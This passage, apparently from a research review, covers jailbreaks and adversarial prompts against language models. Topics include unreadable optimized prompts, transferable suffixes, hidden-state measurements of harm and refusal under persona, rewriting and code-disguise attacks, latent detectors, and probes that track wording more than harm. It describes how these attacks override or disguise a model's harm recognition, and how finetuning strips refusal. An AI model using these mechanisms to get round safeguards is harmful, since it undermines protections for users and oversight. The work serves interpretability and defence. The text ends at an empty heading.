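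An unreadable string selected because it makes a model output "The meeting is at noon" might do so without giving the model any information about a meeting. If the string carried the sentence's meaning, the model should also be able to say when the meeting is and whether it takes place in the morning. Asking such questions can test whether the string carries that meaning, which an exact match between output and target can't show.

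Selecting a string for equivalence doesn't guarantee that it has meaning either, because it could in principle be a trigger that works only together with the translation instruction. The tests after the search, in which other models used the strings for a different task, are better evidence.

More recent models can also write and use text that people find very hard to read, without any search. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to compress documents as far as possible and ignore human readability. The compressed documents mix several languages with abbreviations, emoji and logical symbols. Llama-3-8B's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) was about 177 on these documents, against 10 on the originals. University students answered questions much less accurately from the compressed documents than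 from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high.

Models could also read text compressed by another developer's model. A Claude model answered 94.4% of 214 reading questions correctly from documents that GPT-5.4 had compressed, compared with 94.9% from the originals. Text compressed by Kimi was harder for every model, and Kimi itself kept only about 74% of its normal accuracy on it, which suggests the compression had lost information. Zhu and colleagues say they measured whether models can recover the content, and they make no claim about understanding in a human sense. Their text is built from real words and symbols, so a patient reader of several languages could probably decode some of it. Still, the results show that a text being unreadable to most people is poor evidence that a model can't recover its content.

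### Pairs of prompts with the same effect

Another line of research compares an ordinary prompt with an unreadable one that has nearly the same effect. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) introduced the method and called the unreadable member of each pair an "evil twin". To measure how closely a string $p$ matches a natural prompt $p^*$, researchers sample outputs $d_1, \dots, d_n$ from the model after $p^*$ and compute

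$$d(p^* \| p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\right].$$

A value near zero means that the model is about as likely to produce those outputs after the gibberish as after the original prompt. This is a stricter requirement than triggering one sentence, but the gibberish is still chosen for the outputs it produces.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analyzed such strings token by token. They mostly studied Pythia-6.9B, an open base model, using 208 ten-token strings that each produced the same continuation as a natural prompt. They could delete about a fifth of the tokens without changing the continuation. The last token mattered most and usually led into the continuation as ordinary text would. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers, which many unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords that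 only a few tokens could replace, often ones close in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

Some replacements changed the continuation sensibly. When Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string, the continuation changed from calling a city the largest in Arizona to calling it the largest in Canada. They also examined all replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation, about 3% of the total. The incoming token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of these cases, compared with 48% for the outgoing token. This modest effect suggests that even strings selected purely for their output can work partly through the meaning of their parts.

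Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, examined the hidden states of 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. Simple probes on these states distinguished unreadable prompts from their natural counterparts with high accuracy, but were close to chance at distinguishing one set of natural prompts from another. Melamed and colleagues also converted the hidden states at each layer into next-token predictions. In chat models, the predictions for an unreadable prompt and its natural counterpart started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few.

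Some convergence at the end was inevitable, because the search had selected prompts with matching outputs. The middle layers are more informative because they show that two prompts can lead to nearly the same answer through different internal processing. Matching outputs therefore don't establish that the model represents the two prompts as having the same meaning. Different hidden states don't rule out a shared meaning either, since a probe could presumably also distinguish an English sentence from its French translation.

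### Transfer, fragility and paraphrase

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between a suffix that also works with other requests on the same model and one that also works on other models. These two kinds of transfer have different implications for whether models understand the suffix.

If a string works on a model that wasn't used in the search, it isn't exploiting a quirk of a single network. But models share much of their training data and may share weaknesses, so transfer doesn't establish that they understand the string. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence of a common mechanism. It breaks hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and compares the most active features for different strings. Suffixes found on different models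 had an average overlap of 0.36, where 1 means identical sets of features, while their overlap with random text was 0.09. The shared features could reflect shared content or just a shared way of disrupting refusal.

A suffix that transfers between requests on many different topics can't owe its effect to information about any one of them. At most, it might convey something general, such as that the model should comply. Transfer between tasks is the best evidence for meaning, because a string that only triggers one output shouldn't help with a new question. So Duan and colleagues' question-answering results are more persuasive than their recovery of the original sentences.

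When an unreadable prompt fails without its punctuation, that is only limited evidence that it doesn't work through meaning. A reader who understands a sentence can usually cope with a missing comma, but the test requires the model to reproduce a text exactly, and natural prompts can fail that kind of test too. Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted the superfluous tokens from both kinds of prompt, shuffled the rest, and scored how much of the original continuation survived on a scale from 0 to 1. The unreadable prompts scored 0.03 and the natural ones 0.02.

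Deleting tokens did distinguish natural prompts from unreadable ones. Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove 61% of the tokens in natural prompts without changing the continuation, three times the share for unreadable prompts. The contrast was larger in OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only instruction-tuned model they tested, where they could shorten 92% of the natural prompts but only 27% of the unreadable ones. The natural prompts were about four times as long, so they had more tokens that could be removed, but the difference still suggests that the effect of an unreadable prompt depends more on its exact form.

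Paraphrase is the more direct test. If a model responds to what a string means, other strings with the same meaning should have a similar effect. Duan and colleagues' strings pass a version of this test, since the natural sentence supports the same answers, and more reliably. When a string was selected only for its output, it is often unclear what would count as a paraphrase, because nobody can say what the string means. Replacing single keywords with near-synonyms is about the closest available test, and it works for some tokens.

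Even when a string is made of recognisable words, a model may not be responding to its meaning. *FlipJev* (2026) studied suffixes that changed the answers of a decision model called Jev on 122 of 264 new documents. It considered whether Jev was obeying the suffix as a command, but concluded that the suffix acted like a fixed pattern, because the effect depended on particular words in a particular order.

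### Whether a string that asserts nothing can deceive

A string doesn't have to be readable to assert something. One of Duan and colleagues' examples stands for the claim that the stock price of a company called GoldMine rose by 20% last week. If the price had fallen, a model that recovered this claim from the string would have the same false information as one given it in plain English. Someone who used the string to cause that error could reasonably be said to have deceived the model, provided the model's state met the other conditions for a false belief.

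Cherepanova and Zou's strings are different because there is no obvious claim for the model to get wrong. If LLaMA2 represented one of them as a request to output a certain toxic sentence, it would be correct, since the person who ran the search wanted that output. The model would have done something its developers tried to prevent, but it would not have misunderstood anything. If the model represented no request and the string just made the words likely, it would be even less accurate to call the model "deceived".

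Jailbreak suffixes attached to harmful requests in plain language are harder to interpret, because the model may either misjudge the harm or recognize it and comply anyway. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that these suffixes dominate attention in the last few tokens before the answer and suppress the instruction's contribution, and that suffixes that work on more requests do this more strongly. This looks more like overriding the model's recognition of harm than preventing it, though reducing the instruction's influence could also weaken the model's representation of harm.

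## What hidden states show when an attack succeeds

A jailbroken model may represent a harmful request as harmless, or it may represent the harm and comply anyway. To tell which happened, researchers need separate measurements of harm and refusal from the same run. Earlier studies mostly took one measurement at the end of the prompt and used it for both. Zhao and colleagues identified where to measure each, using chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

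### Requests that a model gets wrong

To separate harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues needed examples of models accepting harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The harmful requests came largely from Sorry-Bench, a dataset with 44 categories of harmful request, some of which models often accept. The harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing alarming words. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle" options, a term from financial trading.

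At each layer and each of the two token positions, they averaged the hidden states of the harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for the harmless requests that it accepted. These averages served as two centres. For each mistaken case they then computed

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}),$$

where the cosine similarity is 1 for two states that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A positive $s$ puts the request nearer to the refused harmful requests, and a negative $s$ puts it nearer to the accepted harmless ones.

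Harmful requests that the model accepts should have a positive $s$ at a position that carries information about harm and a negative $s$ at one that carries information about refusal. The table shows which centre the mistaken cases were closer to on average.

| Position | Harmful requests that the model accepted | Harmless requests that the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the instruction | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
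| Last token of the template | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The requests grouped by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by refusal at the last template token. The grouping by harmfulness held across the layers of all three models. The grouping by refusal appeared in the early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in the later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring tokens, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only one where both the harmful requests the models accepted and the harmless requests they refused grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

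The XSTest result is some evidence that the reading doesn't just respond to violent words. If it did, it should have put a question about "strangling" among the harmful requests. But the test was easier than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues built the harmless centre partly from other XSTest questions that the models had accepted.

### The belief score

To get one number per request, Zhao and colleagues averaged the difference in similarities over all $L$ layers:

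$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^{\ell}_{\text{inst}}, \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^{\ell}_{\text{inst}}, \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmless}})\right].$$

Here $h^{\ell}_{\text{inst}}$ is the hidden state at the last instruction token in layer $\ell$, and the two $\mu$ terms are the centres for harmful and harmless requests at that position. The refusal score, $\Delta_{\text{refuse}}$, has the same form but uses the last template token and the centres for refused and accepted requests.

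Suppose a model had three layers, and a request's similarities to the harmful and harmless centres were 0.80 and 0.60 in the first layer, 0.70 and 0.60 in the second, and 0.50 and 0.56 in the third. The differences are 0.20, 0.10 and −0.06, which average to a score of 0.08. The request therefore counts as harmful, even though it is more similar to the harmless centre in the last layer. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at zero, which amounts to choosing the centre that is more similar on average. They acknowledge that the best threshold may lie elsewhere because the groups probably overlap.

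Zhao and colleagues call these scores the model's "belief" of harmfulness and of refusal. They mean only which group the hidden state falls into, and Herrmann and Levinstein require much more than that for a belief. Zhao and colleagues used steering to test separately whether the models use this information.

In a sample of requests to Llama 2, the two scores rose and fell together when the model behaved correctly, but not when it made mistakes. Harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative harmfulness scores, and many of the harmful requests that it accepted had positive ones. The model complied with those harmful requests even though their harmfulness scores were correct and nobody had used a jailbreak.

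### Why the last position misled earlier studies

Several earlier studies examined hidden states at the last token of the prompt in successful jailbreaks. These states resembled those of harmless requests and had only a small component along the refusal direction. A natural interpretation was that the jailbreak had led the model to represent the request as harmless.

Zhao and colleagues point out another explanation for the resemblance. The model accepts successful jailbreaks by definition, and it also accepts ordinary harmless requests. If the last position mainly carries information about acceptance, the two will look alike there whatever the model has computed about harm. The resemblance therefore can't show whether the attack deceived the model or overrode its refusal.

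Later work supports the idea that this position reflects what the model is about to do. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) kept the attack the same and varied only a context unrelated to safety. It used 50 queries in each of six contexts, five based on personality traits and one plain, for a total of 300 examples. A probe on the final input token separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976, depending on the layer. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe predicted compliance very well, but this doesn't show whether the model represented the request as harmful.

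### Suffixes, persona templates and persuasive rewrites

Zhao and colleagues then computed both scores for three types of successful jailbreak. Unreadable suffixes and persona templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harmfulness score often stayed high. Some persuasive rewrites had a negative harmfulness score, meaning the model represented them as harmless.

Their detection results show more clearly how often each thing happened. They built a detector called Latent Guard, which labels a request harmful if its harmfulness score is positive. It uses centres computed from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of requests that each detector classified correctly. The first three columns contain only jailbreaks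 that had succeeded against the model in question.

| Model | Detector | Unreadable suffixes | Persuasion | Templates | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
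| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |

Latent Guard only checks the sign of the score, so its rows also show how often each model registered an attack as harmful. In every model, at least 91% of the successful suffix attacks registered as harmful. Successful templates also registered as harmful in both Llama models, but 46.5% of those that worked on Qwen2 registered as harmless. Most of the persuasive rewrites that worked on Llama 2 (58.4%) registered as harmless, while three quarters of those that worked on Qwen2 registered as harmful. So the type of attack is only a rough guide to whether a model misjudged the harm, and the same type can have different effects in different models.

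The last column shows that Llama 3 and Qwen2 sometimes failed to register harm even when nobody had tried to disguise it. Of the harmful requests they accepted without any jailbreak, 40% to 45% registered as harmless.

Suffixes and templates, which left the harmfulness score intact, keep the original request word for word, whereas persuasive rewrites, which lowered the score, replace it with different words. In the template that Zhao and colleagues print as an example, the original request also comes at the end, so the last instruction token is the last token of the harmful sentence. The score may therefore have stayed high because the harmful wording was still there, though whether such scores detect anything beyond wording is a separate question.

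Another reason for caution is that the score can be skewed toward "harmful" on unfamiliar text. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the Llama 2 version of Latent Guard caught 72.7% of the unsafe messages but recognized only 35.3% of the safe ones, so it evidently classified most messages as harmful. A score with that tendency might be positive for any prompt ending in gibberish, even if the request was harmless. A good control would be to attach the same suffixes and templates to harmless requests, but the comparison doesn't include one.

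The Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions had the opposite problem. On eight categories from a moderation dataset released by OpenAI, they detected only 20% to 53% of the harmful examples, depending on the category. After Zhao and colleagues added a small number of examples from the relevant category to the harmful centre, such as 50 examples of sexual content, the rates rose to between 83% and 96%. The likely reason is that these models represent harmfulness along more than one direction. In Qwen2, the direction for one category (hate, harassment and violence) had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, while the matching refusal directions had a similarity of 0.89. A negative score can therefore mean that the model didn't represent the prompt as harmful, or that it represented a kind of harm that the centre didn't cover.

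Zhao and colleagues also tested a way of defeating refusal without changing the prompt. They finetuned a model on 50 to 400 examples in which it complied with harmful requests. Afterwards the model accepted harmful requests that it hadn't seen in training, but their harmfulness scores barely changed. It would be misleading to say the model was tricked, because the requests were in plain language and the finetuning changed the model's response much more than its representation of their harmfulness.

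### Persona, rewriting and code disguise

In July 2026, Chua and colleagues at Tsinghua University, Southeast University and Microsoft extended this work to newer models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They measured how far successful jailbreaks lay along the harmfulness and refusal directions, and compared persona framing, semantic rewriting (another model rewords the request until the attack works) and code disguise (the request is presented as a programming task).

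The choice of layer affects how easily the harmfulness and refusal signals can be separated. In Llama 3.1, the two directions were most closely aligned around layer 12 and least aligned between layers 20 and 28. Chua and colleagues took their main readings at layer 27 of 32, where an input can activate one direction without the other. If the Llama 3 model that Zhao and colleagues used is similar, their average over all layers includes some where the two signals are hard to separate.

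At layer 27 of Llama 3.1, the three attacks had different effects:

- Persona framing left the harmfulness signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal.
- Semantic rewriting pushed the harmfulness signal below zero but left the refusal signal active.
- Code disguise suppressed both signals, so that the prompts lay close to ordinary harmless ones.

The persona result fits the "overridden" description and agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found for templates in their two Llama models. Persona attacks are also a relatively clean test. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) observes that researchers can vary the fictional context while leaving the request fixed, so a change in the model's response can't come from rewording the request.

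The rewriting result is harder to explain. If the refusal direction at the last template token reflects the model's coming decision, the model should refuse when that signal is active, yet the rewritten prompts succeeded with it active. Chua and colleagues argue that suppressing either signal is enough to lead the model to comply. That may be right, but it implies that the refusal direction explains less of the decision than the earlier results suggested. Their results for Qwen 2.5 are also difficult to reconcile. They report moderate to high readings on both directions for the rewritten prompts in one analysis, but negative harmfulness readings in another that covers all layers. The two analyses may use different baselines.

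For rewritten requests, the harmfulness reading in Llama 3.1 was most negative in the first few layers and the last few. Early layers have done little processing, so a strongly negative reading there probably reflects the request's vocabulary more than any assessment of what it asks for. Chua and colleagues similarly attribute the effect to rewrites that resemble educational or safety-minded questions, and note that the model represented them as even less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts.

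### The harm signal during the answer

If a model's hidden states represent a prompt as harmless and the model then writes something harmful, its answer may change that representation. Chua and colleagues tested this by measuring hidden states while the model was answering.

They first needed directions suited to that stage. They collected three kinds of answer, which were harmless answers to harmless prompts, refusals of harmful prompts, and harmful answers to harmful prompts. Safety-trained models rarely produce the last kind, so they obtained them by removing the refusal direction from the model's hidden states. For each answer they averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens, and then computed

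$$v^{\text{resp}}_{\text{harm}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v^{\text{resp}}_{\text{ref}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}},$$

rescaling each direction to length 1. Averaging over 32 tokens reduces the influence of any single word. The refusal direction compares two ways of answering harmful prompts, so differences between harmful and harmless prompts should mostly cancel out. The harmfulness direction doesn't have this protection. Its two kinds of answer follow different kinds of prompt, and hidden states during the answer can still draw on the prompt.

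In Llama 3.1, the harm signal was strong during answers to persona prompts and returned during answers to rewritten prompts. The hidden states for both kinds of answer were close to those of the comparison group of harmful prompts, and the refusal signal was also high. During answers to prompts that used code disguise, both signals were moderate, and the hidden states were separate from both the harmful and harmless groups.

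In rewriting attacks, the return of the harm signal during the response is fairly good evidence that the model computes something about its own output. The prompt had registered as harmless, so the later signal probably came from the harmful text the model was producing. In persona framing, a harm signal during the response is weaker evidence, because the signal was already present at the end of the prompt and may have persisted.

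The response-side refusal direction is constructed so that harmful answers score lower than refusals on average. A harmful answer can still score higher than a harmless one, which seems to explain the high refusal reading. Chua and colleagues think the signal comes too late to change the answer, citing earlier work which found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Once a model has started to comply, the text it has already produced also makes further compliance more likely.

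Different attacks produced their strongest signals at different points in the answer, so Chua and colleagues plotted each type at its peak token. The plots therefore show how strong the signal became but not how long it lasted. In Qwen 2.5, the response-side harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama 3.1, so the harmfulness and refusal readings in Qwen partly measure the same thing.

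The evidence on code disguise is also somewhat inconsistent. Chua and colleagues write that the model partially recognizes the harm while answering, but when they discuss the limits of their method, they say these models treat code disguise as fully benign at both stages. The weak signal may be real, but it is little evidence that the model registered the harm.

They state the general finding too strongly when they write that the model "knows what it is producing" and fails to turn that knowledge into refusal. The measurements show that hidden states during the answer carry information that separates harmful text from harmless text, and that the model usually continues anyway. On accounts of representation that require information to be used, this information would not count as knowledge if it did not affect the answer.

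Chua and colleagues set a stricter standard for deception than a false reading at the end of the prompt. They reserve "genuinely deceived" for a possible case in which the model treats both the request and its own answer as benign, and they leave that case for future research. By this standard, the rewriting attack did not genuinely deceive Llama 3.1, because the harm signal returned. But a person who believes a false story, starts to help and then has doubts was still deceived at the start, so a false reading at the prompt could count as deception if it explains why the model began to comply.

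### How the two studies compare

Both studies found that persona attacks can leave the harm reading intact and that rewording can reverse it. The table lists their results by attack type. Chua and colleagues left out unreadable suffixes because earlier research had already covered them. According to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, that research found that suffixes suppress the refusal direction and redirect attention.

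| Attack type | Zhao and colleagues, end of prompt | Chua and colleagues, end of prompt (Llama 3.1) | Chua and colleagues, during the answer (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable suffix | Harm usually registered, refusal low | Not tested | Not tested |
| Persona framing | Harm registered in Llama 2 and 3 but in only about half of cases in Qwen2; refusal generally low | Harm registered, refusal low | Both signals strong |
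| Persuasion or rewriting | Registered as harmless in 25% to 58% of cases, depending on the model | Registered as harmless, refusal active | Both signals strong |
| Code disguise | Not tested | Neither signal present | Both signals moderate |

The row for persuasion and rewriting combines two methods that both replace the original wording of a request. The persuasive prompts in the earlier study used predefined persuasion techniques, while the later study used an automated process that repeatedly revises a request.

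On this evidence, rewriting and code disguise are more likely than suffixes and personas to work by deceiving the model. The harm reading was actively wrong with rewriting, while with code disguise it was close to that of harmless prompts. The model may have misjudged the disguised request, or it may not yet have worked out what the code was for, which would also explain why some harm signal appeared once it had begun to write the answer.

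Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and warn that it may not generalize to larger models. Chua and colleagues measured harm and refusal directions in five model families with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The response-side directions separated in all five, but the separation at the end of the prompt varied. They also found that the best layers for separating the signals lay at similar relative depths in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. This suggests that the geometry persists in larger models, but it doesn't establish that each attack affects them in the same way as smaller ones.

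### Whether successful attacks share one internal state

Differences between attack types suggest that successful jailbreaks don't all put a model into the same internal state, but some studies have found a common pattern across them.

The best evidence for a shared state comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three such models, with 7 to 19 billion parameters, in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They added images to explicitly harmful text. Even a blank image increased the success rate of harmful prompts on one of the models by 28.13%. A blank image gives no reason to think that a request is harmless, so it is hard to see how it could have deceived the model.

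Wei, Li and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token for harmless inputs, harmful inputs that the models refused, and harmful inputs that they answered. The main direction of variation separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the next separated refusals from successful jailbreaks. Simple probes could sort the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about risk, ethics or the law. The researchers conclude that the models recognize the harm but fail to refuse.

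Wei, Li and colleagues were disputing earlier studies that found images impair a model's ability to recognize harm. Those studies mostly used inputs that moved the harmful content from the text to the image, for instance by replacing the name of a harmful activity with "this activity". Wei, Li and colleagues object that such inputs change the wording as well as adding an image, and that an image can't easily convey an abstract harm such as fraud. Both sides may be right about their own data, because the model detects explicit harmful text but may miss harm that is only implied. Text-only jailbreaks show a similar contrast between templates and rewrites.

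The separation between successful jailbreaks and harmless inputs at the last token also suggests that this position carries some information about harm, not just refusal. If it carried only information about refusal, the two groups should be indistinguishable there, because the model answers both. However, the harmless inputs came from different datasets and may also have differed in topic and style.

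Text-only jailbreaks can look equally distinctive. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, examined eight models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters. They stacked the hidden states from many prompts into a three-dimensional array, indexed by prompt $n$, token position $t$ and entry $d$ of the hidden state. They then approximated the array as a sum of simple patterns,

$$X_{ntd} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{dr},$$

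where $a_{nr}$ measures how strongly prompt $n$ shows pattern $r$. These strengths separated jailbreak prompts from harmless prompts clearly, with similar results across the models.

The eight models included three base models and one chat model with its refusal behaviour removed. A jailbreak has little or no refusal to overcome in these four models, so a pattern that also appears in them probably reflects what jailbreak prompts look like more than how they succeed. Kadali and Papalexakis compared jailbreak prompts, successful or not, with harmless ones. They caution that a layer in which the two are easy to separate doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak.

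Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, found a less clear pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They plotted seven families of jailbreak alongside four sets of harmless prompts, including XSTest. The families occupied different regions, spread to different degrees, and partly overlapped with the harmless prompts. This fits the finding that persona framing, rewriting and code disguise have different effects on the same model.

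However, the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to three, and groups that overlap in three dimensions may be easy to separate in the full space. Dang and colleagues say the plots don't settle whether a common safety direction exists. The disagreement with the vision-language study may also be smaller than it seems. All successful attacks could share a component related to compliance, which a suitable probe would find, and still differ in most other respects, including whether the model represented the prompt as harmful.

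Samples of successful attacks are also small and selective. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) started with about 10,000 attack prompts and kept only those where the model refused the original request and answered the attacked version. This left 378 pairs for Llama 2 7B and 176 for Llama 3 8B. A pattern common to those pairs describes the few attacks that worked on a particular model. A model with different weaknesses could let through a different mix of misread and overridden requests.

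## Whether probes detect harm or only wording

Jailbreak studies rely on probes and directions to measure whether a model represents a prompt as harmful. If these respond mainly to wording, they can't show whether a rewrite or a persona prompt changed what the model computed about harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes do respond mostly to wording.

### High scores that don't carry over

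Wang and colleagues tested models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They took the hidden state of each prompt's last token, mainly from the last layer, and used these states to train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two collections was above 98% in every case.

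They then tested the probes on new collections. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the probes labelled correctly for three of the seven models.

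| Model | Harmful training prompts | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
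| Qwen 2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

The probes labelled most of the unfamiliar prompts harmless, whether or not they were. After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probe for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model detected none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, and the probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model detected one in 200. The probes for the smaller Llama model did better with both training sets, which is odd if they were tracking an understanding of harm, because that understanding should, if anything, improve with model size.

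Some of the collapse could come from a misplaced threshold. On a collection that contains only harmful prompts, accuracy is the share of prompts that score above a fixed threshold. If everything in a new collection scores lower than the training data did, a probe can miss nearly all the harmful prompts and still rank them above most harmless ones. AUROC would show this where accuracy can't, because it depends on the ranking of the prompts and not on a threshold.

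Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers that only counted words and short runs of words. On familiar data these scored between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95. The collections therefore differ so much in wording that a high score on familiar data is almost no evidence that a probe detects anything deeper, though this doesn't establish that the probes use the same cues as the classifiers. Probes on the first layer, where a model has done very little processing, also reached 94.2% to 97.9% on familiar data in three models, which supports this conclusion.

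### Substituting words and paraphrasing

In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful terms in each prompt with harmless ones while preserving grammar and length, so that a request about making a "bomb" became one about making "bread". For Llama 3.1 8B with the AdvBench and Alpaca datasets, the probe's accuracy fell from 99.5% on the original data to 20.6% on the cleaned prompts, which means it labelled 79.4% of these harmless prompts harmful. Across three models and several combinations of training data, accuracy on cleaned prompts ranged from 8.0% to 37.0%.

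The probes can't have raised these false alarms by detecting dangerous nouns, because those nouns had been replaced. They must have relied heavily on something that survived the substitution, such as the requests' phrasing. However, the cleaned text is a little strange, and a probe might treat it differently from an ordinary Alpaca instruction for that reason. GPT-4o was instructed to pick words that looked or sounded like the originals, and one sample substitution turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes".

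Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to paraphrase the cleaned AdvBench prompts into different sentence patterns. The share that the probes correctly labelled harmless rose from 24.4% to 82.7% for Gemma 3 4B, from 26.4% to 99.8% for Qwen 2.5 14B, and to 96.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning typical phrasings of harmful requests.

That is plausible, but they don't report how the probes label harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way. A probe that calls most unfamiliar text harmless would also get the harmless paraphrases right, and the results on new collections suggest that these probes do roughly that. If the probes also labelled the harmful paraphrases harmless, phrasing would explain nearly all of their behaviour. If they still labelled those paraphrases harmful, they would be responding to harm as well as to phrasing.

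Individual words also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest questions, such as how to "kill a Python process".

### Why a failed probe doesn't show that the concept is missing

Wang and colleagues attribute these results to flaws in the probes and don't conclude that the models have no concept of harm beyond wording. Their reason is that when they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were malicious, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly.

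That seems broadly right, but the direct test was easy. It used Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, so it doesn't show how the models would have classified the cleaned prompts or the XSTest questions. Unlike the probes, the models couldn't learn the quirks of these collections from labelled examples, but they could still have answered by noticing alarming words. Asking a model to classify a request may also make it compute something that it doesn't compute when it simply receives the request.

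The better reply is that when several properties separate a probe's training examples, the probe will rely most on whichever is easiest to read. For the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca, sentence form predicts the label almost as well as harm does, because ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, consists of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of commands. HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly commands, so a probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful would miss them. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this contrast, but it would help explain why the ForbiddenQuestions probes did so badly.

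In a toy example, the first entry of a hidden state is 3 for a question and −3 for a command, and the second is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The training data contain only harmful questions, at (3, 1), and harmless commands, at (−3, −1). A maximum-margin classifier and a difference-of-means probe both learn the direction (3, 1), so both score a state $(x, y)$ as $3x + y$ and label it harmful if the score is positive.

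| Prompt | Hidden state | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question (in training data) | (3, 1) | 10 | Harmful |
| Harmless command (in training data) | (−3, −1) | −10 | Harmless |
| Harmful command (new) | (−3, 1) | −8 | Harmless (wrong) |
| Harmless question (new) | (3, −1) | 8 | Harmful (wrong) |

The probe gets every familiar prompt right and every new one wrong, even though the second entry records harm perfectly for all four kinds of prompt. With the same hidden states but training data that included all four kinds, form would no longer predict the label, the best direction would be (0, 1), and the probe would make no mistakes.

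Sentence form can't fully explain the real probes' results. Dolly also contains questions, such as one about the difference between hardwood and softwood, yet the Llama 70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions labelled only 5.4% of Dolly as harmful. The probe had probably learned some combination of form and subject matter.

A failed probe is evidence that a concept is missing only if the probe would have found the concept had it been there. We have no reason to assume this when harm coincides in the training data with an easier cue that the probe could learn instead. But anyone can raise this objection to any failed probe, so the claim that the concept was present becomes convincing only when a better probe finds it.

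### Token position, training data or method

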